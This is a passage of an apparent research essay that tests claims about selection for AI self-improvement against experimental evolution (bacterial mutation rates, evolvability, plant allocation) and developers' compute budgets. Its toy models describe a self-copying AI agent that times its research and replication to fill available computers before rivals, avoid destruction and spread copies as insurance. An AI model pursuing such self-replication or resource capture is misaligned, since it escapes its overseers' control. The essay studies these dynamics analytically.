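Results from other species are less consistent. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps bred for fast learning, which lived as long as control wasps, had as much fat and laid as many eggs. The only sign of a drawback was that the wasps gradually lost their learning advantage once the researchers stopped selecting for it. However, the wasps' comfortable conditions may have hidden other drawbacks, since the harm to Mery and Kawecki's larvae appeared when they competed for food. Male worms bred to learn smells better were less active and died sooner, but they fathered more offspring, so the change may have benefited them overall.

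*Nematode mind*, a review of learning in worms, warns that a negative correlation between two traits doesn't prove that they compete for the same limited resources. A gene might, for example, improve memory and damage some unrelated organ. If learning reduces fitness because it uses energy that the body needs elsewhere, any learner with limited resources, including an AI, should face a similar trade-off. But a reduction caused by how fly genes happen to work has no bearing on software.

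Software can also avoid some constitutive costs. A fly has to feed its brain all day, while a large model that nobody is using can sit on a disk and consume almost no resources. An AI agent could keep a very capable system in reserve and use a small one that needs little compute for routine work. It would still need compute to train the large system and to run it when needed, but not while that system sat idle.

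The most secure conclusion from the fly experiments is that competition among flies does not push learning as high as it can go. Mery and Kawecki produced better learners in a few months, so the flies already had enough genetic variation to learn much better. Natural selection had left that variation unused, even though learning is useful to wild flies.

### When only copying speed counts

Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, tested an extreme case in which complexity had almost no benefit. They used the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. In nature this RNA carries instructions for the virus's protein coat and for part of the enzyme that copies the RNA. In the test tube the researchers supplied the finished enzyme and the chemical building blocks, so the RNA only had to be copied.

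They let the copying run for 20 minutes, moved a small sample to a fresh tube and started again. Over 74 transfers they shortened the interval in stages to 5 minutes, which favoured the molecules the enzyme finished copying first.

The RNA lost the ability to produce infectious virus after the fourth transfer. By the 74th, it had lost 83 per cent of its length and was multiplying 15 times as fast as the original. Most of the gain came from the shorter length. Because each molecule was about a sixth as long, the same rate of synthesis produced about six times as many copies. The enzyme also built the new RNA 2.6 times as fast, which accounts for the rest of the increase.

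If fitness means copying speed alone, selection can favour a type that has lost nearly all its other abilities. But Spiegelman's RNA could keep copying after this loss only because the researchers kept giving it an enzyme that it could no longer help to make. Inside a bacterium, without a complete virus to supply the enzyme, it would have left no copies. The nearest equivalent in software might be a small self-copying program on computers that people power and maintain. Like the ants in the first section, such programs could be very numerous and control almost nothing.

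### Whether thinking pays for its energy

A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* made a general argument for expecting results like these. All thinking, including building deep models of the world, attending to detail and deliberating at length, uses free energy (energy available to do work). Selection therefore works against any intelligence that an agent doesn't need, so a fairly stupid agent can outcompete a clever one. The commenter suggests this helps explain why animals are not the perfectly rational agents of economic theory, and why evolution took so long to produce humans.

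The commenter accepts that intelligence has risen over the history of life, but attributes the rise to new energy sources that greater intelligence made accessible at several points. When the energy supply is fixed, the most competitive arrangement of matter is often not the smartest. If physics limits technology, the new sources will eventually run out, and "locusts", self-copying space probes with just enough intelligence to spread and consume, could come to dominate. This would be Spiegelman's result on a cosmic scale, and it would contradict the strong claim because locusts would have no use for further improvement.

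Others in the discussion replied that intelligence brings in energy as well as using it. Animals build detailed models of the world because the models help them find food and avoid danger. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as "unnecessary", and the species that thinks the most on Earth also has the most resources. On this view, the burden of proof is on the sceptics about intelligence.

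Both sides could agree that an extra unit of thinking is worthwhile if it brings in more energy than it uses, and that selection should favour more intelligence until extra thinking stops being worthwhile. But agreeing on this doesn't settle where that point lies for agents far smarter than people, which is what they disagree about.

Humans are good evidence that the point can lie well above the intelligence of any other animal, but they are only one case, and the benefits came slowly. Human ancestors had unusually large brains for perhaps two million years before farming, and they were probably fairly rare for most of that time. Once their large brains did give them an advantage, no other animal could catch up.

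Another reply was that an intelligent agent can think for a long time but does so only when the result is worth the energy. This answers part of the commenter's argument, especially for software, which can leave its largest models idle. But somebody still has to build that capacity, and if the agent rarely needs it, building it takes more resources than using it.

Another reply was that in a war between civilisations, more probes are of little use to the side with a bad strategy, so the winning side would probably combine simple machines with very intelligent ones. That seems right as long as the locusts have enemies, but neither type would win outright, and most of the machines might be simple. If the locusts had already consumed everything, there might be no energy left for an intelligent rival.

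### Bacteria that mutate faster

Brains and learning improve an individual. Evolvability, a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable variation in future, is closer to what a self-improver would invest in. Bacteria can raise it by mutating more often. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988, in which 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from one strain, grow in flasks on a limited supply of sugar.

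Paul Sniegowski, Lenski and a colleague reported in 1997 that three of the 12 populations had evolved mutation rates about 100 times the original. Sniegowski (2017) dates these changes to about generations 2,500, 3,000 and 8,500. By 50,000 generations, six populations had become hypermutators, according to the long-term experiment's page *Changing Mutation Rates*. In each case, a mutation had damaged a gene that repairs or protects DNA.

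A much higher mutation rate reduces fitness only slightly, even though most mutations that have any effect are harmful. The ancestral strain makes only about 0.0005 point mutations per genome per generation. At 100 times that rate, about 95 in 100 offspring still have no new mutation, and many of the mutations that do occur make no difference. The estimated total loss of fitness in the LTEE is about 1 per cent.

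A fitness disadvantage of 1 per cent is still enough to eliminate nearly every new hypermutator. But new ones keep appearing because the relevant genes break in between one in a million and one in 100,000 cells per generation. Losses balance new arrivals when hypermutators make up between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the population, which is the rate of breakage divided by the disadvantage. Each hypermutator is 100 times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next beneficial mutation that takes over the population, so if they make up 0.05 per cent of the population, together they have about a 5 per cent chance of producing it. After 14 such takeovers, the chance that a hypermutator has produced at least one is 1 − 0.95^14, or about one half.

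A single beneficial mutation is usually enough to spread a hypermutator's damaged repair gene. The bacteria in these flasks do not have sex, so the gene stays in the same genome as the mutation and spreads with it, which biologists call hitchhiking. Once hypermutators are half the population, the odds are 100 to 1 that the next beneficial mutation to spread will also arise in one of them.

These results show that self-improvers can displace types that improve more slowly, even though faster improvement carries a steady disadvantage that starts before the benefits arrive. But that disadvantage was only about 1 per cent, so the experiment supports the weak claim much better than the moderate claim that winners devote most of their resources to improvement.

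The mutation rate in one population later fell. Wielgoss (2012), in *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population*, traced the earlier rise to a mutation in the gene *mutT* that increased the rate about 150-fold. Mutations in a second gene, *mutY*, then arose separately in two lineages of the population and reduced the rate by 40 to 60 per cent. By then the population had made many of its largest gains and was improving more slowly, so the harm from extra mutations was greater relative to the remaining benefits.

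In the LTEE, the mutation rate stayed at roughly 60 to 90 times the original. Selection may have stopped there because a mutator cell that halves its rate halves the harm from mutation but still produces about 50 times as many beneficial mutations as a cell with the original rate. Returning to the original rate would reduce the harm a little further but give up nearly all of the advantage. So selection did lower the rate as the benefits of faster mutation shrank, which suggests that an agent that never cuts back on self-improvement would be at a disadvantage, but the best rate remained far above the ancestral one.

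Biologists still debate whether selection adjusts mutation rates in any useful sense, according to *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*. A high rate may spread because it happened to be in the same genome as a beneficial mutation, even if it isn't the best rate for the population. Mutation is also a crude way to improve, since a bacterium cannot reject a harmful change before its offspring inherit it. An AI developer can test a modified model and discard it if it is worse. This avoids much of the damage that hypermutators suffer, although testing also takes resources.

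### Lineages that came from behind

A lineage can also be more evolvable without mutating any faster. For *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population* (2011), Woods, Barrick and colleagues thawed bacteria that Lenski's group had frozen at generation 500. They knew from later samples which lineage would take over the population. At generation 500, two bacteria from the eventual winners were 6.3 per cent less fit than two from lineages that later died out. If the gap had stayed the same, the eventual winners would have gone extinct in about 350 more generations.

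Woods and colleagues tested whether the winners had just been lucky to get a rare and very good mutation in time. They started ten new populations from each of the four bacteria and let all 40 evolve separately for 883 generations, about as long as the winners and losers had lived together in the original flask. The first beneficial mutations had larger effects in the winners' populations, but would still have left those populations about 4.5 per cent behind the losers'. By the end, the winners' descendants were on average 2.1 per cent ahead.

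In the genomes that Woods and colleagues read, the winners had accumulated 16 mutations and the losers 15, so a faster mutation rate was not the explanation. The groups differed in how their mutations combined. Mutations in *spoT*, a gene that regulates many others, had appeared in 6 of the 20 winners' populations and in none of the 20 losers'. When the researchers put one of these mutations into both kinds of bacteria, it gave the winners a large advantage and the losers none, because an earlier mutation in the losers, useful when it first arose, cancelled its benefit.

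The losers had made a quick gain that kept them from making a larger one. The winners tended to come from behind each time, which is evidence that a comeback like the self-improver's in the first section can happen repeatedly in a real population. But not every winner's descendant beat every loser's, and the winners might have died out after a few hundred more generations of bad luck.

The winners made no sacrifice for the future, either. Their early mutations happened to combine better with later ones. Similarly, an AI developer's method might score slightly worse today but combine better with later discoveries. That developer could win without spending a larger share of its budget on research than its competitors, because its method had more room for improvement.

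### A gene that evolved to mutate

In Lenski's flasks, selection could act on evolvability only through the success of individual cells. Barnett, Meister and Rainey, in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), made whole lineages compete. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium with two forms that do well under different conditions. One produces a lot of cellulose and builds a mat on the surface of the liquid. The other doesn't, and thrives in the mat the first has built.

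Each lineage had to switch repeatedly between the two forms through new mutations. The researchers gave it six days to switch in one direction and three days in the other, then started the next round from a single cell of the required form. If they found none, the lineage was extinct, and they replaced it with a copy of a surviving lineage. They ran four groups of eight lineages.

Two groups evolved mutation rates 300 and 350 times the original throughout the genome. A third died out when all its lineages failed to switch. In the remaining group, which went through 80 switches, one gene became extremely prone to a particular mutation that turned it off and on, but the general mutation rate did not rise.

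The mechanism depends on a sequence of seven DNA letters near the start of the gene. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so an extra copy of the sequence shifts everything after it out of step and disables the gene. Losing the extra copy repairs the gene, and so does gaining two more, because three extra copies add 21 letters, a multiple of three. Repeated sequences tend to slip out of place when a cell copies its DNA, and they slip more often as the number of repeats grows. With five extra copies, the gene mutated about 10,000 times as often as in the ancestor.

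Once lineages began to switch by this route, the extinction rate per switch fell from 26 per cent to 10 per cent. Unexpectedly, 21 per cent of the cells that used the repeat to make the harder of the two switches had also picked up another mutation, compared with 6 per cent of those that switched in another way. At least some of these extra mutations were useful, and in one lineage two of them together raised fitness in the mat-building form by about 40 per cent. Barnett and colleagues suggest that an early switch leaves more time for other improvements to spread. If that is right, getting better at one recurring problem can speed up progress on others, much as believers in self-improvement expect.

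Before the repeat took over, the gene had gone through 24 mutations, each of which helped cells make the switch they needed at the time, so no cell had to give up fitness for this future benefit. As a side effect, several of the mutations made cells read the gene more often, eventually about 30 times as often as at the start, and frequent reading makes DNA more likely to mutate. Selection among lineages then kept those whose past mutations happened to make later switches easy.

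*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* cites the experiment as proof that selection can favour evolvability directly. The experiment is strong evidence for this, although the mutation-prone gene evolved in only one of the four groups. Barnett and colleagues call their procedure contrived and say that such strict selection on lineages is probably limited in nature. They think it does occur among disease-causing bacteria, which carry many mutation-prone genes of the same kind and must keep changing their surface to escape the immune system.

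### When the capacity to improve is worth having

The first condition is that the environment changes often enough. Suppose an evolvable lineage pays 1 per cent of its fitness per generation, as hypermutators do, and survives each change with the odds that Barnett and colleagues found, 90 per cent against 74 per cent for an ordinary lineage. If the environment changes every *T* generations, the evolvable lineage gains on the ordinary one when

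(0.90/0.74) × 0.99^*T* > 1,

which holds for *T* up to 19. With a change every 10 generations, it gains about 10 per cent on its rival per cycle. With a change every 50 generations, it loses about 26 per cent. These numbers mix two species and are only an illustration, and an ordinary lineage might also survive more easily if it had longer to prepare.

Barnett and colleagues tested the effect of faster change more directly. They took bacteria with one extra copy of the seven-letter sequence, made the populations 30 times smaller and required a switch every day. Most of the 32 lineages managed the first switch by dropping the extra copy, and all of these died out at the second. The survivors had added copies instead. After ten switches they carried eight extra copies on average, and some carried 16.

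*Nematode mind* notes that selection favours learning when conditions vary within a single lifetime but are fairly predictable. If conditions hardly vary, an inherited habit works as well and needs no training, and if they vary at random, a lesson is out of date by the time the animal can use it. The *Pseudomonas* always faced the same two challenges, and the gene that evolved helped with only those. Selection for evolvability can therefore produce a narrow specialist rather than an agent that improves at everything.

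A type also has more to gain from trying new things when it is far from the best available design. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* describes *E. coli* that evolved under rising levels of alcohol. When the researchers stopped raising the alcohol level, the mutation rate dropped quickly. The cells had not repaired their damaged genes, so other mutations had probably compensated for the damage. Cells from the high-mutation lines died off very fast once growth stopped, which would favor a lower mutation rate as soon as there is less left to adapt to.

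A mutation rate can also be too high for a population that still has much room to adapt. Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, engineered bacteria with four different mutation rates, up to 100 times the normal one, and let them evolve for 3,000 generations. Modest increases helped the bacteria adapt, but the highest rate held them back. This result is slightly at odds with Lenski's populations, where mutators with a similar increase took over. A possible explanation is that a mutator can outcompete the other bacteria in its flask while accumulating harmful mutations that slow it down later.

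Present AI systems are very probably far from the best possible designs, and their markets change within months. In both respects they are more like the bacteria that gained from faster mutation than those that later evolved lower mutation rates. This is a good reason to expect heavy investment in improvement for now, but it gives little reason to think that investment will continue indefinitely.

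The remaining condition is whether selection acts on individuals or lineages. If it acts on individuals, a capacity to improve has to become useful before less burdened rivals eliminate it, or else spread with an improvement it has already produced. This hitchhiking works best when the capacity and the improvement stay together, as they do in asexual bacteria. If selection acts on lineages, an individual can be slightly less fit than its neighbours and still belong to the lineage that survives. Barnett and colleagues think lineage selection is more important than biologists generally assume, because lineages need only differ in their potential and coexist long enough for the difference to show.

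A developer's successive models form a lineage in roughly this sense. If a company fails to produce a competitive successor, it may lose its customers and chips to one that succeeded, much as a surviving lineage of *Pseudomonas* replaced an extinct one. This selection could reward developers that are good at improving their models, but it would be limited because only a handful of companies build the most capable models and few of them have failed so far. Barnett's successful group, by comparison, consisted of eight lineages that went through 80 rounds with frequent extinctions.

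## How much effort to put into improving

Faster mutation lowered the fitness of Lenski's hypermutators by only about 1 per cent, whereas the moderate claim is about agents that spend most of their resources on improvement. How much an agent should spend depends on how much each unit of effort will add later and how much time remains to benefit from the improvement. In allocation theory, biologists study the same problem in organisms that must divide their resources between growth and reproduction.

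### Growing first and reproducing later

An annual plant has one season to grow and set seed. Its leaves produce new tissue, which it can turn into more leaves or into seeds, but only the seeds survive the winter. Dan Cohen's *Maximizing final yield when growth is limited by time* (1971) worked out which schedule gives the most seed by the end of the season. The plant should put all its new tissue into growth until a certain date, then switch entirely to seeds.

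In a simplified version, each gram of leaf makes 0.05 grams of new tissue a day, either leaf or seed, and the season lasts 100 days. A new gram of leaf needs 20 days to make a gram of seed, so making leaf first yields more seed only while more than 20 days remain. The plant therefore does best by switching from leaf to seed on day 80. Starting from one gram of leaf, it ends with about 55 grams of seed. A plant that switches on day 50 gets 30 grams, one that switches on day 95 gets 29, and one that makes only seed from the first day gets 5.

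In *Modeling social insect populations II*, Macevicz and Oster (1976) reached a similar result for insect colonies that live for a single season. The colony should first produce only workers, which gather food but don't reproduce, and then only males and future queens. According to the thesis *Optimal time--energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects*, the switch should happen roughly one generation before the season ends if doubling the investment always doubles the return. Many wasp, bumblebee and sweat bee colonies do grow in two distinct phases.

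In both schedules, the plant spends most of the season growing, much as the moderate claim predicts for AI. But a plant that kept growing until the frost would leave no seeds. Similarly, an agent that wanted only to improve would leave no copies unless it also had some reason to make them.

The sharp switch from growth to reproduction depends on assumptions that often don't hold for real plants. *Annual Plant Life Histories and the Paradigm of Resource Allocation* (1992) traces it to the assumption that growth and reproduction are independent apart from competing for resources. In many plants they aren't, because flowers develop from buds, and earlier growth determines how many buds there are. McMorris and Ledder (2025), in *Optimal allocation of two resources in annual plants*, modelled a plant that must manage two resources. Under the optimal strategy, the plant grows and reproduces at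 the same time for a while before it turns entirely to reproduction. An AI developer also needs several resources, including chips, staff and data from users, so a gradual shift may be more realistic for it than a sudden one.

### How many ribosomes a bacterium should have

Bacteria in steady conditions can keep a fixed division of resources because they don't have to adjust to changing seasons. The part of a bacterium most like a self-improver is the ribosome, which builds proteins, including those in new ribosomes. More ribosomes allow faster growth as long as the cell can supply them with amino acids, the building blocks of protein. But the enzymes that turn food into amino acids are also proteins, so making more of them leaves less material for ribosomes.

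A cell needs both ribosomes and supply enzymes to grow, so it grows fastest at an intermediate share of ribosomes. As a made-up example, suppose that half of a cell's protein has fixed duties and that the cell divides the other half between ribosomes and supply enzymes. Each group can support a growth rate proportional to its share, and the lower of the two rates limits the cell. If a gram of enzymes supports as much growth as a gram of ribosomes, the cell grows fastest with 25 per cent of its protein in each. The best share for ribosomes falls to 10 per cent on poor food, where the enzymes are a quarter as effective, and rises to 40 per cent on rich food, where they are four times as effective.

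Real bacteria behave much like this. In 2010 Matthew Scott, Terence Hwa and colleagues reported that the ribosome share in *E. coli* rises linearly with growth rate as its food improves. In *Emergence of robust growth laws from optimal regulation of ribosome synthesis*, Scott, Klumpp and colleagues (2014) then explained how a simple response sets the right share. A larger supply of amino acids triggers the production of more ribosomes, and this response brings the cell to its fastest growth on many kinds of food. According to *An optimal regulation of fluxes dictates microbial growth*, the amount of RNA in a cell, most of which is in ribosomes, also increases with growth rate in many other microbes.

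However, bacteria don't allocate their protein solely to grow as fast as possible. *A coarse-grained resource allocation model of carbon and nitrogen metabolism* cites evidence that *E. coli* and baker's yeast could maintain their growth rate without a significant part of their protein. The surplus may be a reserve that helps them adapt when conditions change.

In the example, the best cell puts four fifths of its flexible protein into ribosomes on rich food and one fifth on poor food. The moderate claim could likewise be true where resources are plentiful and false where they are scarce. The comparison is limited, though, because ribosomes make more ribosomes, not better ones. A bacterium that adds ribosomes is more like a developer that buys chips than one that discovers a better way to use them.

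### A worked example with a deadline

Research can make every later copy more productive. The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how the best amount of research depends on its returns.

An agent starts alone, improves itself for *τ* months, and then does nothing but copy itself until month *T*. Its copying rate, *a*(*τ*), depends on how long it spent improving. The final number of copies, *N*, is given by

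ln *N* = *a*(*τ*)(*T* − *τ*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. An agent that never improves has a rate of 0.1 a month, so its numbers double about every seven months.

Let *T* be 50, and suppose the rate rises by 0.01 for every month of improvement. Then ln *N* = (0.1 + 0.01*τ*)(50 − *τ*), which is highest when *τ* is 20. The agent copies itself at a rate of 0.3 for the remaining 30 months and ends with about 8,100 copies. An agent that never improves ends with about 148, and so does one that improves for 40 months, which copies faster but has only ten months left to do it. An agent that improves for all 50 months ends with the best design but makes no copies.

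It makes sense to do the research before copying. An agent that copied itself in March and did research in April could swap the two months, do the same amount of research, and copy itself at the higher rate the research made possible.

The best time to switch follows from a simple rule. Another month of improvement raises the copying rate by some percentage and uses up a fraction of the months left for copying. The agent should switch when these are equal, that is, when

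*a*′(*τ*)/*a*(*τ*) = 1/(*T* − *τ*),

where *a*′ is the monthly gain in the rate. In the example, after 20 months the rate is 0.3 and still rising by 0.01 a month. That is a thirtieth of its value, and 30 months remain.

Other assumptions about the returns to research give very different answers. The copying rate might compound at 10 per cent a month, or it might approach a ceiling of 0.3 with a time constant of ten months, so that every ten months of work closes about 63 per cent of the remaining gap.

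| How the copying rate responds to research | Best months of improvement when *T* = 50 | Final copies when *T* = 50 | Best months of improvement when *T* = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.01 a month | 20 | 8,100 | 245 |
| Compounds at 10 per cent a month | 40 | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 490 |
| Approaches a ceiling of 0.3 | 12 | 9,100 | 35 |

With compounding returns, the best agent always switches away from self-improvement about ten months before the end, so the longer the period, the more it looks like a relentless self-improver. But this requires the compounding to continue, and over 500 months the agent would have to reach about ten trillion doublings a second, which is physically absurd. With steady returns, the best agent always spends slightly less than half its time on improvement. With a ceiling, each tenfold increase in *T* adds only about 23 months of research, and the share of time spent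 on it falls from 24 per cent to 7 per cent.

These shares of time also overstate how much of the population's total effort goes into research. In the case with steady returns, one agent does 20 months of research, and its copies then do about 27,000 agent-months of copying. Research takes up 40 per cent of the calendar time but less than 0.1 per cent of the total effort. The moderate claim is about how much effort goes into improving, so it would be false here even though the winner needed its research to succeed.

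### Helpers, enemies and an unknown end

In the model, only the original agent does research. If copies can help, the best plan may be to copy first. Suppose 20 copies do research 20 times as fast as one, and consider plans in which the agent copies itself, then stops for research, then copies again. With steady returns, the best of these plans is for the agent to copy itself at the original rate for about 30 months, until there are 20 copies. All 20 then do research for ten months, getting ten times as much done as the lone researcher did in twice the time. The group copies itself for the last ten months and ends with about 29 billion copies, compared with 8,100 for the lone researcher.

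That result depends heavily on how well the copies work together. If they repeat one another's experiments, so that research speed grows only with the square root of their number, the best plan is roughly 15 months of copying, 15 of research and 20 more of copying, which produces about 19,000 copies. Evidence on the returns to AI research therefore matters more than the general shape of the model. In either case, an agent that wants the best possible design may have to spend its early months on something other than design.

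Enemies make it less attractive to improve before copying. Suppose a lone agent faces about a 10 per cent chance of destruction each month until it begins to copy itself, after which its lineage is safe. With steady returns, it now produces the most copies on average, about 1,400, by improving for 15 months first. Improving for the full 20 months produces about 1,100. If the monthly risk reaches about one in three, the agent should start copying immediately.

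Waiting 15 months gives the best average, but about 78 in every 100 agents that wait that long are destroyed and leave no copies, while the other 22 leave about 6,300 each. This could be an excellent strategy for a type that already has thousands of members in different places, but it would probably wipe out a type with only one. Improvement might also make the agent harder to destroy, in which case it would be worth waiting longer.

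Rivals can hurt an agent without attacking it, by taking the available computers first. The agent's aim is then to fill those computers with its own copies as soon as possible. If there is room for 1,000 copies, an agent with steady returns finishes fastest by improving for 16 months, and fills the computers in month 43. An agent that never improves takes 69 months. If there is room for only ten copies, the fastest agent improves for five months and finishes in month 20, three months ahead of one that never improves. Improving helps less when there is room for fewer copies because there is less copying left to speed up.

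The model also assumes that the agent knows when the period will end. Suppose instead that the period has a 2 per cent chance of ending each month, so that it lasts 50 months on average. A lineage's growth factors multiply over many such periods, so the best plan maximises the average logarithm of the number of copies. With a ceiling on improvement, the best time to switch moves only from 12 months to 14. With steady returns it doubles from 20 months to 40, because an agent that has survived for 30 months can still expect another 50. Under this 40-month plan, the period ends before more than half of the agents start copying themselves.

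When returns compound, an agent can put off copying itself forever. If it gains 10 per cent from another month of research and faces only a 2 per cent risk that time will run out, waiting seems better. The same reasoning applies every month, so the agent keeps waiting unless its monthly gains fall below 2 per cent or it commits in advance to a date.

Plants face similar uncertainty about when drought or frost will come. Amir and Cohen (1990), in *Optimal reproductive efforts and the timing of reproduction of annual plants*, found that a sharp switch from growth to reproduction is still best in unpredictable conditions if selection favours the highest average yield of seeds. But a lineage that leaves no seeds in one bad year may die out, which is a reason to start some reproduction early. Several insect species produce workers and reproductive offspring at the same time, and biologists usually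 interpret this as insurance against an early end to the season or a shortage of food. An AI system with many copies could insure itself similarly by having some copies spread while others did research.

### What AI developers spend on research

AI developers constantly choose between training new models and serving customers, because they can use the same chips for either. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs.

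The best public estimates of how developers divide their compute come from the research group Epoch AI. The table combines its estimate for OpenAI with its later figures for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Research and development (R&D) includes training.

| Developer and period | Revenue | Compute for R&D | Compute for serving users | R&D share of this compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
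| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $53 million | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $27 million | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

All four spent most of this compute on improving their models, as the moderate claim predicts. The result is less clear when staff and other expenses are included, because R&D compute was 42 per cent of total expenses at Anthropic, 45 per cent at MiniMax and 59 per cent at Z.ai. Some of the staff also do research, so the full research share is higher, but it can't be calculated from these figures.

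The Chinese figures come from the documents the two companies published when they sold shares in January 2026, and are the most reliable. Those for Anthropic and OpenAI come from press reports, partly based on projections made before the year ended. The OpenAI estimate also leaves out the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Including it would lower the research share.

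Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, basic research and other development work.

OpenAI's research share may have fallen since then. Epoch AI gives a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025. Elsewhere, it reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That would put the 2025 budget at about $17 billion and the research share at a little over half, though the R&D and budget figures may not cover exactly the same things.

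More recent figures for Anthropic come from the prospectus for its share sale in November 2026. In the first half of 2025, the company's compute and infrastructure expense was twice its revenue. In the first half of 2026, it was 55 per cent of revenue, or $8.9 billion against $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the third quarter, the expense was nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, while revenue was $17 billion. Customers therefore now pay Anthropic more than it spends on compute for all purposes, though these totals don't show what share went to research. Anthropic still made an operating loss in the third quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to expensive compute bought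 at short notice, and also cited a donation programme.

Anthropic's stated plans come close to the moderate claim. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, the core of the business. On this reading, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't close the loop. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes a passage saying that AI may "imminently" meet the company's definition of dramatically accelerating progress. Rijo also reports commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That computing capacity could serve customers as well as research, so the commitments are partly a bet on demand.

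Some forecasters expect research to take an even larger share. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that once AI systems do most of the leading company's research, the company will use 35 per cent of its compute for experiments, 20 per cent to create training data, and 5 to 10 per cent to run the AI researchers themselves. Only about 20 per cent will go to outside customers. Both the forecast and the moderate claim depend on research continuing to produce large benefits.

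Investors' money makes all this weak evidence about what selection favours. OpenAI spent more on R&D compute in 2024 than it earned from customers, and Z.ai's total expenses in the first half of 2025 were more than 11 times its revenue. Unlike a plant, which cannot use next summer's sunlight now, a developer can spend for years based on what investors expect it to earn. The share it spends on research then reflects those expectations, which may be wrong. Anthropic has become less dependent on investors' money but can still raise a lot of it. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) then proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise about $59 billion at the midpoint.

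Investors also exert a form of breeder selection by deciding which developers get to grow. If they prefer companies with ambitious research plans, such companies will become common whether or not they would have won on customer revenue alone.

Still, investors lose their own money when they are wrong, and some of their bets have done very well. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, after a year in which it spent most of its compute on R&D. This is decent evidence that heavy research spending can pay, but budgets are so unequal that there is no comparable company from which to judge what a smaller research share would have achieved.

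Allocation theory gives another reason for caution. A plant that will flower on day 80 and one that will never flower look the same on day 40, because both are putting everything into growth. Developers that spend a large share of their resources on research may likewise be early in a period of high returns, and plan to serve more customers once those returns decline. They would look more like relentless self-improvers if they kept that share high after progress had slowed and they had only their own income to spend.

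## How fast the returns to improvement shrink

### Fifty thousand generations of bacteria

How long it is worth improving depends on how quickly further gains become harder to find. The longest direct measurement comes from Lenski's *E. coli* populations. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes how researchers move 1 per cent of each population into fresh sugar solution every day. The cells then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.7 generations, and run out of food. To measure progress, the researchers thaw frozen ancestors and let them compete with their descendants.

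Fitness in these contests is the evolved bacteria's growth rate divided by the ancestor's, so bacteria with a fitness of 1.3 double 1.3 times while the ancestor doubles once. Discover's *Lessons from a 28 Year-Long Evolutionary Experiment* puts fitness at about 1.3 after 2,000 generations and 1.8 after 50,000. The average gain therefore fell from about 0.15 per thousand generations in the first 2,000 to about 0.01 per thousand after that.

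Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Richard Lenski asked in 2013 whether fitness was approaching a ceiling. They compared two curves that both flatten with time. One is a hyperbola, which gets ever closer to a maximum. The other is a power law,

fitness = (1 + *bt*)^*a*,

where *t* is the number of generations, and *a* and *b* are constants chosen to fit the data. It has no maximum. As *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* recounts, both curves fitted the 50,000 generations well, but the power law fitted much better. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski also fitted the curves to the first 20,000 generations alone. The power law then predicted the later measurements accurately, while the hyperbola predicted too little improvement.

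The two curves give similar results within the experiment but very different ones beyond it. The table extends both curves from Discover's two rounded values, so the later figures are only illustrative.

| Generations | Fitness under the power law | Fitness under the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 50,000 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 100,000 | 1.93 | 1.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.45 | 1.86 |

Under this power law, each doubling of the number of generations raises fitness by about 7 per cent. After generation 50,000, the next 7 per cent would take another 20 years in the laboratory, and the 7 per cent after that another 41. The returns keep shrinking, but fitness has no upper limit. Under the hyperbola, fitness can never pass 1.86, so further gains eventually become negligible. By the previous section's rule for when to stop improving, an agent whose copying rate followed the power law should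 spend about 9 per cent of any long period on improvement. Under the hyperbola, the best share falls towards zero as the period gets longer.

The usual explanation for the slowdown is that a beneficial mutation helps less in bacteria that are already fit, which biologists call diminishing-returns epistasis. According to The LTEE, the experiment's website, a model with this effect produces the same power law if it also includes competition between lineages that carry different beneficial mutations. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) argues that a slowing fitness curve alone does little to distinguish between explanations, because some models in which mutations don't affect one another also fit it. For instance, a population's gains might shrink because it uses up its largest improvements first.

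An AI developer would want to know which explanation applies to its own research. If gains shrink because the best ideas in one area are used up, moving to a new area can restore the gains. But if each idea helps less because the system is already good, gains keep shrinking even with a steady supply of equally clever ideas.

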